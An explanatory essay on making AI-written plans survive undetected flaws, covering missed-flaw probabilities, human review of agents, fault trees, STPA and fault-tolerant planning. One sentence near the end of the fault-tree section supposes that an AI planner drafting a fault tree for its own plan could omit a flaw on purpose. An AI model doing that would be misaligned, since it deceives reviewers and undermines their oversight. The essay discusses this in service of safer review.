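# Plans that survive an undetected flaw in a single step

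## How missed flaws accumulate when every step must be right

The simplest way to check a plan is step-by-step review, in which someone judges whether each step is correct and approves the plan if none looks wrong. But reviewers miss errors, and when the result depends on every step, one missed error spoils the plan even if every other step is sound. Over a long plan, a small chance of missing an error at each step adds up to a large chance of failure. Reliability engineering, which studies how systems fail when their parts do, has dealt with the same problem in machines for decades, largely by building systems that keep working after a part has failed.

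The problem is worse when an AI system writes the plan and people have to approve it, because the system may know the subject better than its reviewers do. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes such a setting in his open agency model. Generative models propose competing plans, and other models criticise and compare them. Separate agents with bounded tasks then carry out the chosen plan in increments, with revisions based on monitoring. Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that plans in private and then acts on the plan. The framework separates roles but doesn't specify which systems fill them, so one very capable model could fill them all.

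Drexler's follow-up essay, *Role Architectures: Applying LLMs to Consequential Tasks*, assigns the choice among plans to humans, supported by AI evaluation. It also recommends that little depend on any one proposal or action, since the models will "occasionally make serious mistakes". *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement, goes further and bases trust on a structure in which "no component is critical". But dividing up the roles does not by itself create such a structure. If a person approves a hundred-step plan in which every step must be right, all hundred steps are critical, however many models competed to write it.

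In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new database, and an AI system proposes four steps: export the records, load them into the new database, switch the wards and the pharmacy over, and delete the old database. The export step's list of tables to copy omits the one that holds older entries on drug allergies. The list is long and plausible, and the reviewer approves it. The export runs without an error message because it copies everything on the list, and the load succeeds because everything in the file arrives. Doctors begin to work with a database that is missing some patients' allergies. The plan's only mistake is the omitted table, and every later step works as intended, including the last, which deletes the only complete copy of the records.

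A flaw is an error in a step, such as the missing table, that would spoil the result if nothing corrected or contained it. A missed flaw is one that passes review.

### The baseline

Let f be the probability that a step contains a flaw, and m the probability that review misses a flaw that is there. A step then carries a missed flaw with probability q = f · m. If the steps are independent, so that a missed flaw in one makes a missed flaw in another neither more nor less likely, a plan of n steps is free of missed flaws with probability

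(1 − q)^n.

If 5% of steps have a flaw (f) and review misses 10% of those flaws (m), each step has a 0.5% chance of containing an undetected flaw (q = 0.005). A 100-step plan then has a 61% chance of containing no undetected flaws, and a 1,000-step plan has a 0.7% chance. The chance falls below 50% at 139 steps. The table keeps f at 5% and varies the quality of review.

| Steps | No review | m = 10% | m = 5% | m = 1% |
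|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

This old formula appears regularly in work on language models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states it as a proposition and adds an upper bound, which in our notation is e^(−nq). The bound depends only on nq, the expected number of missed flaws per plan. The odds of success are still tolerable when nq is 0.5, where the bound is about 61%, but they are below 1% when nq is 5.

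Better review makes longer plans feasible. The number of steps at which a plan still has probability s of containing no missed flaws is n = ln s / ln(1 − q), which for small q is roughly proportional to 1/q. A reviewer who catches nine flaws in ten therefore allows plans about ten times as long at the same level of confidence. At even odds, that means 138 steps instead of 13. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from the same relation, that once accuracy per step is high, a small further gain greatly lengthens the feasible task. But the relation also makes long plans demanding. To bring the 1,000-step plan to 90% through better review alone, the reviewer could miss only about one flaw in 475.

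The number of steps in a plan depends partly on how finely one divides it. Four steps at q = 0.005 give the hospital a 98% chance. But "export the records" covers dozens of operations, and if each of the four steps consists of 25 operations, each with the same q, the chance is 61% again. Many deployed agents (language models that act through software tools) have so far run only short plans, where the table shows the least risk. One study of deployed systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), found that 68% of them run at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

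### How much reviewers miss

The 10% for m is an illustration, and the true figure seems to depend heavily on whether the flaw is visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code with a visible failure, or code with a silent defect that still passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects and felt confident anyway. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect that they already had. The hospital's missing table is a silent defect.

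Presenting an agent's work more clearly may not help reviewers catch many more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a technology firm supervised a web-browsing agent through a written log of its steps. Person and agent together failed in ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, five of ten attempts to collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and one of nine attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart. These counts mix the agent's errors with the reviewers' misses, so they can't be used to estimate m, and the samples are tiny. A follow-up tested a redesigned display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed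 an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

Some flaws can't be found by reading the plan. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart had received only two. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that this kind of mismatch between listed and executed actions was the most frequent agent error in its formative study. A reviewer who reads the plan before it runs cannot catch such errors, so for them m is 100%. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) sorts errors in AI-written plans into missing, needless, incorrect and misordered steps. Missing steps pose a different problem, because the reviewer has no line to stop at. The hospital plan, for instance, never compares the new database with the old one, so a reviewer could approve every line and the plan would still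 lack the step that would have exposed the gap.

m also changes over a long plan. An interviewee in the *Looks Fine to Me* study described examining the system's work at first, then letting it run once it seemed to be doing a good job. Suppose m is 10% for the first fifty steps and rises to 30% for the next fifty. The chance of a clean 100-step plan drops to 37%, from 61% if m had stayed at 10%.

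### When flaws are not independent

Independence is the assumption most likely to be false. If q is 0.005 for each of 100 steps and the steps can depend on one another in any way, the chance of a clean plan can lie anywhere between 50% and 99.5%. It is lowest, at 1 − nq, when no plan has more than one flaw, and highest when a flaw in one step always occurs with flaws in all the others.

Real flaws probably cluster, since one misunderstanding tends to spoil several steps. For example, the 100 steps might form ten blocks of ten, each with a 0.5% chance that a misunderstanding puts a missed flaw in every step, and otherwise no missed flaws. The expected number of missed flaws is still one half, but the plan has none 95% of the time, compared with 61% when flaws are independent. The plans that do have missed flaws have about ten each, instead of one or two. Clustering therefore helps if a single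 flaw would ruin the plan anyway, but hurts if the plan is designed to survive a flawed step by relying on the other steps being sound.

Differences in error rates between whole plans also make flawless plans more common than the average rate suggests. If half of all 1,000-step plans come from a domain that the planner and the reviewer have mastered, with q practically zero, and the other half have q = 0.01, the average q is still 0.005. But about 50% of the plans have no missed flaws, compared with the 0.7% that the baseline predicts. An average error rate is therefore of little use for judging long plans unless one also knows how evenly the errors are spread.

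Multiplying the average f by the average m can understate the risk, because steps that are hard to write are often hard to check. For example, half the steps might be easy, with f = 1% and m = 2%, and half hard, with f = 9% and m = 18%. The averages over steps are still 5% and 10%, but a 100-step plan now has only a 44% chance of having no missed flaws, because most of the flaws are in the steps where reviewers are most likely to miss them. Anyone estimating m should therefore measure the share of actual flaws that reviewers miss, and should distrust a test in which they check an even sample of steps.

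The best-known dispute over this assumption concerns language models. Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that if each token (a word or fragment of a word) has an error probability e, the chance that a text of n tokens is correct decays as (1 − e)^n. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that this bound is tight only if errors are independent, and that it becomes loose when a model can look back over its own output. The reply seems right, and it means that error rates should not be multiplied without considering how the steps are connected. But a plan still fails if there is a missed flaw in a step that must be right.

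### Steps in series and in parallel

The formula gives the chance that a plan contains no missed flaw. Whether that is also the chance that the plan works depends on how the steps fit together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes basic ways to arrange components in its handbook page *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?* In the series model, components fail independently and the system fails when the first component does. In the parallel model, the system survives one or more failures because another component does the same job. NIST also lists variants, such as a system that works as long as at least r of its n components do, and one with a standby unit that stays off until another unit fails.

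A series system works only if every component works. If the components work with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the system works with probability p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ. The baseline is this product with every p equal to 1 − q, so it describes the failure of a plan exactly when the plan needs every step. A parallel system fails only if all its components fail. If either of two steps would do, and they fail independently, both carry a missed flaw with probability q², which is one in 40,000 at q = 0.005.

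Most real plans mix the two. If only 40 of 100 steps are indispensable and each of the others has a perfect substitute, the plan works with a probability of 82%, though it contains a missed flaw 39% of the time. Wang and colleagues summarise an experiment that suggests how large the effect can be in practice. Researchers injected faults into the messages between cooperating AI agents. Agents in a flat arrangement still completed 53% of their tasks because evidence could reach them by another path, while agents in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%.

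Review is a small parallel arrangement. A reviewed step goes wrong only if the planner errs and the reviewer misses the error, which is why f and m multiply. In a series plan, one such pair of failures at any step is enough to make the plan fail, and a longer plan has more steps where this can happen. Fault-tree analysis, which traces a harmful outcome back to its causes, would count each pair as one minimal cut set. A second reviewer lowers q at every step but does not change the series structure.

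### What can happen to a missed flaw

A plan survives a flaw that review missed only if the flaw is later overridden or bypassed, someone corrects it, or its harm is contained. The hospital can bypass a flaw by having two exports written separately and loading every record that appears in either. If one export omits the allergy table, the other can still supply it, and nobody needs to discover the mistake. Staff can also find and correct the flaw, for instance by comparing record counts after the load and running the export again. If the flaw remains, the pharmacy can limit the harm by keeping its own allergy list and blocking a dangerous prescription, although the new database is still wrong.

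Bypassing a flaw requires a second way of getting the result that does not share the flaw. Undoing an error requires a check that reveals it while it can still be reversed. Containment requires only a safeguard between the error and the patient, so it works even when the result is wrong and cannot be reversed, but it leaves the hospital with a repair to make.

Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents replanned and changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. Because every run in the sample had failed, the study shows how recovery fails but not how often agents notice an error and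 recover. No human has yet checked the annotations.

An uncorrected flaw can also cause others. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong earlier outputs in a model's history, its later accuracy fell. This doesn't affect the baseline, where the first missed flaw already makes the plan fail, but it matters a good deal when a plan can recover. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that uses invented rates. Each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without recovery, but about 60% do if each step also has a 25% chance of cleaning up a contaminated run. The error rate per step is the same in both cases.

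In the hospital, how much staff can recover depends on the order of the steps. Until the final step deletes the old database, staff who notice the missing allergies can switch the wards back to it and export the table again. After that, they can recover the missing allergies only if another copy exists.

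## Finding single points of failure with a fault tree

A reviewer who checks the hospital's plan line by line can judge whether each step looks right, but may not notice how much depends on it. In fault-tree analysis, the analyst starts with an outcome to avoid and works backwards to the smaller failures that would cause it, alone or in combination. A failure that could cause the outcome alone is a single point of failure.

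The method comes from American missile and aerospace programmes of the early 1960s. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that early in the Apollo project, NASA estimated the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely. The figure was so low that it discouraged NASA from making such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Two years later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published what became the leading manual, the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981).

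### From the outcome back to its causes

The analyst first defines the harmful outcome, which engineers call the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts get this definition wrong surprisingly often, for instance because they never check it with the person who has to act on the result.

For the hospital, the top event is "records permanently lost", meaning that every copy of at least one patient record is gone. Each tree covers only one outcome. A mistake in switching the wards over could show a doctor the wrong chart, but it can't erase one, so it belongs in a different tree. So does a dangerous prescription that a doctor writes while the allergy entries are missing but still recoverable. A few trees can still cover a lot. Analysts of the Minuteman missile drew only three, for different kinds of unwanted launch or ignition.

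The analyst then asks what would immediately cause the top event, then what would immediately cause each of those causes, and so on. The NASA handbook recommends taking very small steps. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. An analyst who jumps straight to the possibility that the water company turned off the supply will miss the valves and pipes in between.

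Logic gates connect the causes. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it does, and the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. The events at the bottom, which the analyst does not break down further, are called basic events.

A hospital record is permanently lost if it is missing from the new database AND the old database is gone. The plan deletes the old database, so any record missing from the new one will eventually be lost. A record is missing from the new database if the load drops it OR the exported file never contained it. The file lacks the record if the export skips something on its list of tables OR the list is wrong. This gives three basic events: a faulty load, an incomplete export and a wrong table list.

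The wrong list needs its own event in the fault tree, rather than being treated as a kind of incomplete export, because another step might use the same list. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise developing a tree to the level where the best failure data exist, and further when an event may not be independent of others.

### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would cause the top event, and its order is the number of events in it. The hospital's first plan has three minimal cut sets, each of order one.

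Suppose the incomplete export and the faulty load each have a probability of 0.005, and the wrong table list has a probability of 0.0005. These invented figures are the probabilities that a flaw occurs and review misses it. If we split each event into a planner's error and a reviewer's miss, every cut set would have order two, but the risk would be the same. We can therefore compare the orders of cut sets only when their events are described at the same level of detail.

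If basic events are independent, the probability of a minimal cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. Adding up the cut sets gives an approximate probability for the top event:

P(top) ≈ Σ P(Mᵢ), where P(Mᵢ) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ

For the first plan, this gives 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.0005 = 0.0105, or about one migration in 95. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two cut sets occur together. The exact figure is 0.01047. The approximation is good as long as the sum stays below about 0.1, but it is too rough for the 100-step plan with q = 0.005, where the sum is 0.50 and the true figure is 0.39.

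Real trees can have over a million minimal cut sets, so software usually drops the least likely ones. Some programs skip the cut sets and calculate the exact probability of the top event from the tree's logic. This is faster, but someone who wants to improve a plan needs the list of cut sets. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how to also use cut sets to find the actual causes of a failure that has already happened.

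### Ranking the sets and changing the plan

Analysts usually rank the sets by order first. Vesely and colleagues explain why with round numbers. If each component fails with a probability of about one in a thousand, a single failure has that probability, a pair has a probability of one in a million, and a triple one in a billion. But order is only a rough guide, so analysts also rank the sets by probability. Two events with a probability of 5% each make a pair with a probability of 0.0025, five times as likely as the hospital's wrong table list.

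After ranking the cut sets, the planner changes the design to remove the worst ones. In *Risk and Planning for Mistakes II*, a Carnegie Mellon lecture on systems with machine-learning components, Kang teaches students to repeatedly find the minimal cut sets and modify the design to eliminate some of them. The students don't have to calculate probabilities, which are especially hard to estimate for software.

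The hospital's obvious change is to keep a backup. Suppose a technician makes one separately before the migration, the hospital retains it after deleting the old database, and it fails with a probability of 0.005. A record is now lost only if it is missing from both the new database and the backup. But the technician's script copies the tables on the same list as the export, so a wrong list spoils both. Write E for an incomplete export, L for a faulty load, T for a wrong table list and B for a failed backup. Then

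loss = (E OR L OR T) AND (B OR T).

Multiplying this out gives six combinations: EB, ET, LB, LT, TB and TT. TT is the same as T, and the other combinations containing T are redundant because T alone is enough. That leaves three minimal cut sets.

| Minimal cut set | Order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong table list | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Incomplete export and failed backup | 2 | 0.000025 |
| Faulty load and failed backup | 2 | 0.000025 |

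The total is about 0.00055, or one migration in 1,800. The backup makes permanent loss about 19 times less likely, but the wrong list now accounts for 91% of the remaining risk, up from 5% in the first plan. If the backup did not depend on the list, the total would be 0.0000525, which is 200 times lower than in the first plan and about ten times lower than with the shared list.

The technician could avoid this by copying the database files whole, which requires no list. Every minimal cut set in the tree would then be a pair. Or the hospital could keep the shared list and compare it with the database's own catalogue of tables. If that check made a wrong list ten times less likely, the total would be about 0.0001, though the plan would still have a cut set of order one.

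The handbooks also recommend checking the pairs for hidden links. Vesely and colleagues suggest labelling every component with details such as its manufacturer, location and operator. Any cut set whose events all share a label is suspect, since one cause might trigger them all. For a plan written by an AI system, useful labels might include the model that wrote each step, the files it read and the person who reviewed it. If one model wrote both the export and the backup script, they may contain the same misunderstanding, which would make 0.000025 too low. Vesely and colleagues warn that when all the cut sets are pairs or larger, the calculated figures may be far below the true ones and are mainly useful for comparing designs. Engineers often describe this dependence between failures with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also affect its duplicate.

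The same problem arises when AI agents pass work to one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that an agent typically accepts a flawed input that a human colleague might question. If harm requires two agents to be wrong, the fault tree shows two errors that must both occur. But if the second agent is wrong whenever the first is, the first agent's error is enough to cause harm and is therefore a single point of failure.

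However, sharing information does not always destroy independence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) concerns self-driving systems in which a safety layer guards against faults in a machine-learning layer, but also uses that layer's information about lane markings. The paper argues that the original safety guarantee still holds because faults in lane detection are causally separate from the faults the safety layer is there to catch. The hospital's backup lacks this separation because it takes its list from the process it is supposed to back up.

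### Which events deserve attention

Importance measures rank individual events. The Fussell–Vesely importance of an event is the share of the top event's probability that comes from minimal cut sets containing it. It answers the question of where the present risk comes from. The Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event if the event is certain to happen, minus its probability if the event is certain not to happen:

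Birnbaum(i) = P(top | i happens) − P(top | i does not happen)

Birnbaum importance measures how much the outcome depends on an event, regardless of how likely the event is. Fussell–Vesely importance is roughly the Birnbaum importance times the event's own probability, divided by the probability of the top event.

| Event | Fussell–Vesely, first plan | Fussell–Vesely, shared-list backup | Birnbaum, shared-list backup |
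|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete export | 48% | 4.5% | 0.005 |
| Faulty load | 48% | 4.5% | 0.005 |
| Wrong table list | 5% | 91% | about 1 |
| Failed backup | not in plan | 9% | 0.01 |

The third column adds up to more than 100% because each pair counts towards both of its events.

Fussell–Vesely importance helps identify where extra review would reduce risk most. With the shared-list backup in place, halving the probability of a wrong list cuts the total risk by 45%, while halving the probability of an incomplete export cuts it by only 2%. Before the backup was added, reviewing the export would have reduced risk more than reviewing the list.

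The Birnbaum measure is safer when the probabilities are uncertain. The wrong list scored about 1 in the first plan too, even though it contributed only 5% of the risk, because a wrong list always made the plan fail. If the true probability of a wrong list were 0.01 instead of 0.0005, the Fussell–Vesely figure for the first plan would have been badly misleading, but the Birnbaum figure would hardly have changed. Nobody has decades of failure records for plans written by a new AI model, so the Birnbaum measure probably deserves more weight for those plans than for a power station.

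The tree can also show what would guarantee success. A minimal path set is a set of events whose prevention rules out the top event, and from which no event can be left out. The plan with the shared-list backup has two such sets. One consists of a wrong list and a failed backup, and the other consists of a wrong list, an incomplete export and a faulty load. A reviewer who has time to check only two things thoroughly should check the list and the backup.

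Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, less than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability. If the same is true of plans written by AI systems, reviewers could gain much by concentrating on a few steps, provided the fault tree is correct.

### Rules against single failures

Some industries require safety-critical designs to have no single point of failure. Vesely and colleagues point out that the criterion "no single component shall fail the system" is equivalent to having no minimal cut set of order one.

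The NRC's single-failure criterion is such a rule. It requires important safety systems in a nuclear power plant, such as emergency core cooling, to work even if one component fails. Several failures caused by a single occurrence count as one failure. The hospital's shared-list backup would not satisfy the criterion, because one wrong list ruins both the export and the backup.

NASA has applied a stricter rule to human spaceflight. Its requirements for the International Space Station state that two failures, two operator errors or one of each should not lead to a catastrophe. A fault tree for a catastrophic hazard should therefore have no minimal cut set of order one or two. The agency's later human-rating requirements set a minimum tolerance of one failure, and a safety analysis of the particular design determines whether it needs more. They exempt items such as the primary structure, which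 designers can't sensibly duplicate and have to make strong enough instead. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites a similar rule for civil aircraft, that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure condition.

These rules are useful because a reviewer can often tell whether one mistake would make a plan fail without estimating how likely that mistake is. But a rule that only counts failures will reject a plan with one very unlikely single point of failure and accept one that would fail from a much more likely combination of two failures.

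Such a rule also works only for the single failures that the search finds. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS flight-control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow. The design process had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in that sensor.

### Failures that nobody listed

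A fault tree contains only the failures that its author thought of and considered realistic, according to the NASA handbook. The calculated total doesn't show what is missing. If the hospital's analyst had overlooked the table list, the calculated risk of the plan with the backup would have been 0.00005, one-eleventh of the figure with the list included.

Failures of AI agents may be especially hard to list in advance. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records of failed multi-agent runs and found that in 45% of one hand-built set, the model provider's content filter had crashed the run and the software around the agents had then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Existing lists of failure types had no category for this, so an analyst who drew a fault tree from them would have missed the most important event in that set.

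One remedy is to build the list from experience. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI coding systems, recommends deriving failure categories from the records of one's own agents. Another is to work forwards as well, asking what would follow if each step went wrong. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that finding a complete set of accident sequences generally requires working in both directions, because working backwards keeps the analysis focused on the outcome and working forwards keeps it broad.

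Safeguards can introduce new failures. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, whose failure becomes a new hazard. For this reason, Vesely and colleagues insist that a changed design is a new system and needs a new analysis. Suppose the agent that makes the hospital's whole-file backup also has permission to delete the old database, the new one and the backup. A single badly worded deletion command could erase all three, so the plan would again have a single point of failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, separating destructive capabilities from the rest, and keeping backups where the agents can't access them.

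### Harm without a faulty step

A plan can also cause harm when every step does what it should. Suppose the hospital makes its export and its backup at two in the morning and switches the wards over at six. Both copies are complete, the load has no errors, and the final step deletes the old database as planned. But night staff kept entering records in the old database until six, so four hours of entries are lost. The backup doesn't contain them because it was made at two. A reviewer could check each step against its description and find nothing wrong.

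Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long used such cases to criticise fault trees and related methods, most fully in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that these methods treat accidents as chains of failures, although safety and reliability are different properties. A system can be reliable and unsafe if its parts work as specified but interact badly. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its landing legs normally produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, and the software probably treated this as touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Leveson also doubts that analysts can assign meaningful probabilities to software errors, since software doesn't wear out and does the same wrong thing whenever the same conditions arise.

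Evidence from aviation gives her some support. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its specified safety requirements. They trace the accidents to the earlier validation of those requirements, when engineers have to foresee the hazards.

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It also begins with the losses to avoid, but then describes the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early, too late or out of order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. The analyst then looks for reasons why each harmful case might occur, including the controller having an incorrect model of the system's state.

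In the hospital, one command is "delete the old database". The migration agent might give it too early, while the old database still holds entries that the new one lacks, because its only feedback is that the load finished without an error. This leads to a safety constraint, which can be found without estimating any probabilities. The agent may delete the old database only after the wards have stopped writing to it and a comparison has found every record in the new one. The constraint covers the night's entries as well as an incomplete export, a faulty load and, provided the comparison doesn't use the same list, a missing table.

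Defenders of fault trees can reply that Leveson's criticism applies more to careless use of the method than to the method itself. The NASA handbook allows human and software errors in a tree and distinguishes between a failure and a fault. If a drawbridge opens because its operator gave the command at the wrong moment, the bridge has not failed, but its opening is a fault and belongs in the tree. The hospital's analyst could add "staff enter records after the export" as a basic event. Kang's version of the method offers a way to find this event. Students first write down what the design assumes about its surroundings, then treat each broken assumption as a possible cause. For a lane-keeping system, one such assumption is that the driver responds to a warning. The hospital's plan assumes that nobody writes to the old database after two o'clock.

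This reply is right about what a fault tree can include, but less convincing about how analysts find what to include. The night's entries go into a tree only once someone has thought of them, whereas analysts using STPA routinely check the timing of every command. They can still overlook things, for example by leaving a controller out of the model.

A second reply is that STPA doesn't measure how much risk remains, a complaint that Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) make about it and related methods in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*. An STPA analysis of the hospital could show that a wrong list would ruin the backup, but not that the list accounts for 91% of the remaining risk. Even rough probabilities help a hospital that has money for only one improvement decide which to make, though someone who shares Leveson's distrust of such figures may not miss them. The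 two methods seem more useful together, with STPA's questions used to find the events and a fault tree used to work out which combinations would make the plan fail.

### Fault trees and AI agents

There is still little direct evidence on fault trees for AI agents. Karim and colleagues study a similar method, but they trace single failure paths instead of building fault trees, using a warehouse robot and a banking agent as examples. In the robot example, corrupted sensor data delays computation, which then leads to unsafe movement. They simulated how often such a path ends in catastrophe, and the controls reduced that probability for the robot by a factor of about 1.5 within a 0.75-second window. The parameters are default values and the scores are not calibrated to real losses, so the results allow comparisons at most. Because the method follows one path at a time, it doesn't produce the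 list of failure combinations that makes a fault tree useful for redesigning a plan.

Other researchers have tested how well language models do safety analysis themselves. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) had models diagnose malfunctions using 126 existing fault trees, which averaged 140 nodes. The paper attributes the models' failures mainly to weak planning. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) asked models to write the scenarios for a hazard and operability study, in which a team normally works out what each deviation from an industrial process's normal operation could lead to. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid, and the safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedures.

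If the results for fault trees are similar, a person would have to check any tree that a model drafts. Invalid branches are easier to catch because the reviewer can see them, but a missing branch is as hard to notice as a missing step in a plan. If the planner drafts the tree for its own plan, it could also leave a flaw out of the tree on purpose.

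## Plans with a fallback for every failed step

A fault tree shows which single failures would ruin a plan, but someone still has to write a plan that no single failure would ruin. Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, has methods for this. They choose the steps so that every step that can fail has a fallback.

Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004) observed in *Fault Tolerant Planning* that actions usually work, but hardly any action is certain to. They also observed that earlier planning methods tended towards one of two extremes. Some produced plans that reach the goal only if things go well. Others required plans that reach it however many actions fail, and such plans often don't exist. For example, a driver who might get a flat tyre on every kilometre can't carry enough spares for all of them.

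A k-fault-tolerant plan lies in between. It reaches the goal in every run with at most k failures, whichever steps fail. Jensen and colleagues compare it to a twin-engined aircraft, which can recover from losing one engine but perhaps not from losing both. In a fault tree for such a plan, every minimal cut set would contain at least k + 1 failures. The guarantee holds whether chance or an adversary determines which steps fail.

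### Counting the failures

In this model, each action has one primary effect, which is what happens if it works. It may also have several secondary effects, which are the ways it can fail. When the hospital loads its records into the new database, the primary effect is that the database contains all the records. A secondary effect might be that it contains only half of them because the connection dropped.

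The planner then adds a fault counter to its description of the world. A state s becomes a pair (s, f), where f is the number of failures so far, and the plan starts with f = 0. An action can change the pair in two ways:

(s, f) → (s′, f) if the action works

(s, f) → (s″, f + 1) if it fails, which the model allows only while f < k

In the altered model, every action works after k failures. A plan that always reaches the goal there is k-fault-tolerant in the original model. So any method for writing plans that survive every possible failure can also write plans that survive k failures.

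Jensen and colleagues point out that, for k = 1, one can check a given plan by using an ordinary planning program to search for a way to recover from each possible failure. If each of 100 steps can fail in three ways, this takes at most 300 searches. They note that the same method doesn't work for finding a plan, because if there is no way to recover from some failure, the main plan has to change and the searches start again. This is encouraging for anyone who reviews plans written by an AI system, because checking a plan is easier than finding one, at least if the list of possible failures is right.

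### Building the main plan and the recovery plan together

Jensen and colleagues' algorithm for one failure, 1-FTP, builds two plans at once, working backwards from the goal. The main plan applies until something fails, and the recovery plan applies afterwards.

In each round, the algorithm looks for actions that, if they succeed, lead to a state the main plan already covers. It adds such an action to the main plan only if every possible failure leads to a state the recovery plan covers. If no action qualifies, the algorithm extends the recovery plan backwards by one step and checks again. It finishes when the main plan reaches back to the starting state. If the recovery plan can't grow any further and still no action qualifies, the task has no one-fault-tolerant plan. The recovery plan needs no fallbacks, because the one permitted failure has already happened.

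1-FTP was about twice as fast as the general method in tests on models of a spacecraft, a power grid and a power plant. It extends the recovery plan only when it has to, so its plans can be longer than necessary. In one small example, its plan takes four steps in the worst case, although a three-step plan exists.

The tests also showed how much fallbacks depend on spare equipment. The model of NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft could include only two of the four original errors because the electrical system lacked redundancy. In a model of a Belgian steel plant, machines 1 and 4 perform one treatment, machines 2 and 5 another, and machine 3 a third. Every machine can break down permanently except machine 3, the only one without a duplicate. A one-fault-tolerant plan for this plant would therefore offer no protection if machine 3 broke. Anyone relying on such a guarantee needs to know which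 failures the model leaves out.

### The robot with spare tyres

Domshlak (2013), in a paper also called *Fault Tolerant Planning*, gives a small example in which a robot has to drive from x1 to x5. Its shortest route goes through x3 and x4. The roads from x1 to x2 and from x1 to x3 are safe. On any other road the robot may get a flat tyre, and then it either arrives with the flat or stays where it was. It starts without a spare, but it can pick one up at x2 and another at x3.

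| Flats tolerated | Route | Actions if nothing fails | Chance of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1, x3, x4, x5 | 3 | 81% |
| 1 | x1, x3 (take spare), x4, x5 | 4 | 97.2% |
| 2 | x1, x2 (take spare), x1, x3 (take spare), x4, x5 | 7 | 99.6% |

Domshlak's model has no probabilities. The last column assumes that each attempt at a risky road has a 10% chance of a flat, that a flat leaves the robot where it was, and that the robot sticks to its plan.

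Working backwards explains the routes. To tolerate one flat, the robot must have a spare with it at x4, because there is none to pick up there. It passes one at x3, so it only has to stop and take it. To tolerate two flats, it needs two spares at x4, but x3 has only one. The other is at x2, so the robot has to go there first and come back, which changes the route from the first move.

A flat can also add two actions, one to change the tyre and one to repeat the move, so the two-fault plan takes up to 11 actions. A reviewer who didn't know the plan's purpose might well think the trip to x2 was a mistake and delete it.

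### How hard such plans are to find

Classical planning, which assumes that every action works, is in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description. Solving them may still take a very long time. Domshlak proves that fault-tolerant planning is also in PSPACE if each action has a single intended effect, so in this worst-case sense it is no harder than classical planning.

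The proof uses a procedure that follows the main line of the plan. At every step that could fail, it checks whether the goal can still be reached from the state that failure would produce, with one fewer failure allowed. Only about k of these checks are in progress at once, and each requires storing only a state and a step count.

The argument no longer holds when an action has two or more intended effects, as a medical test does if both results are normal outcomes. The plan can then branch at every step without using up any of its permitted failures. Domshlak shows that the problem becomes EXPTIME-hard, which means that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the length of the description. Planning for any number of failures is equally hard.

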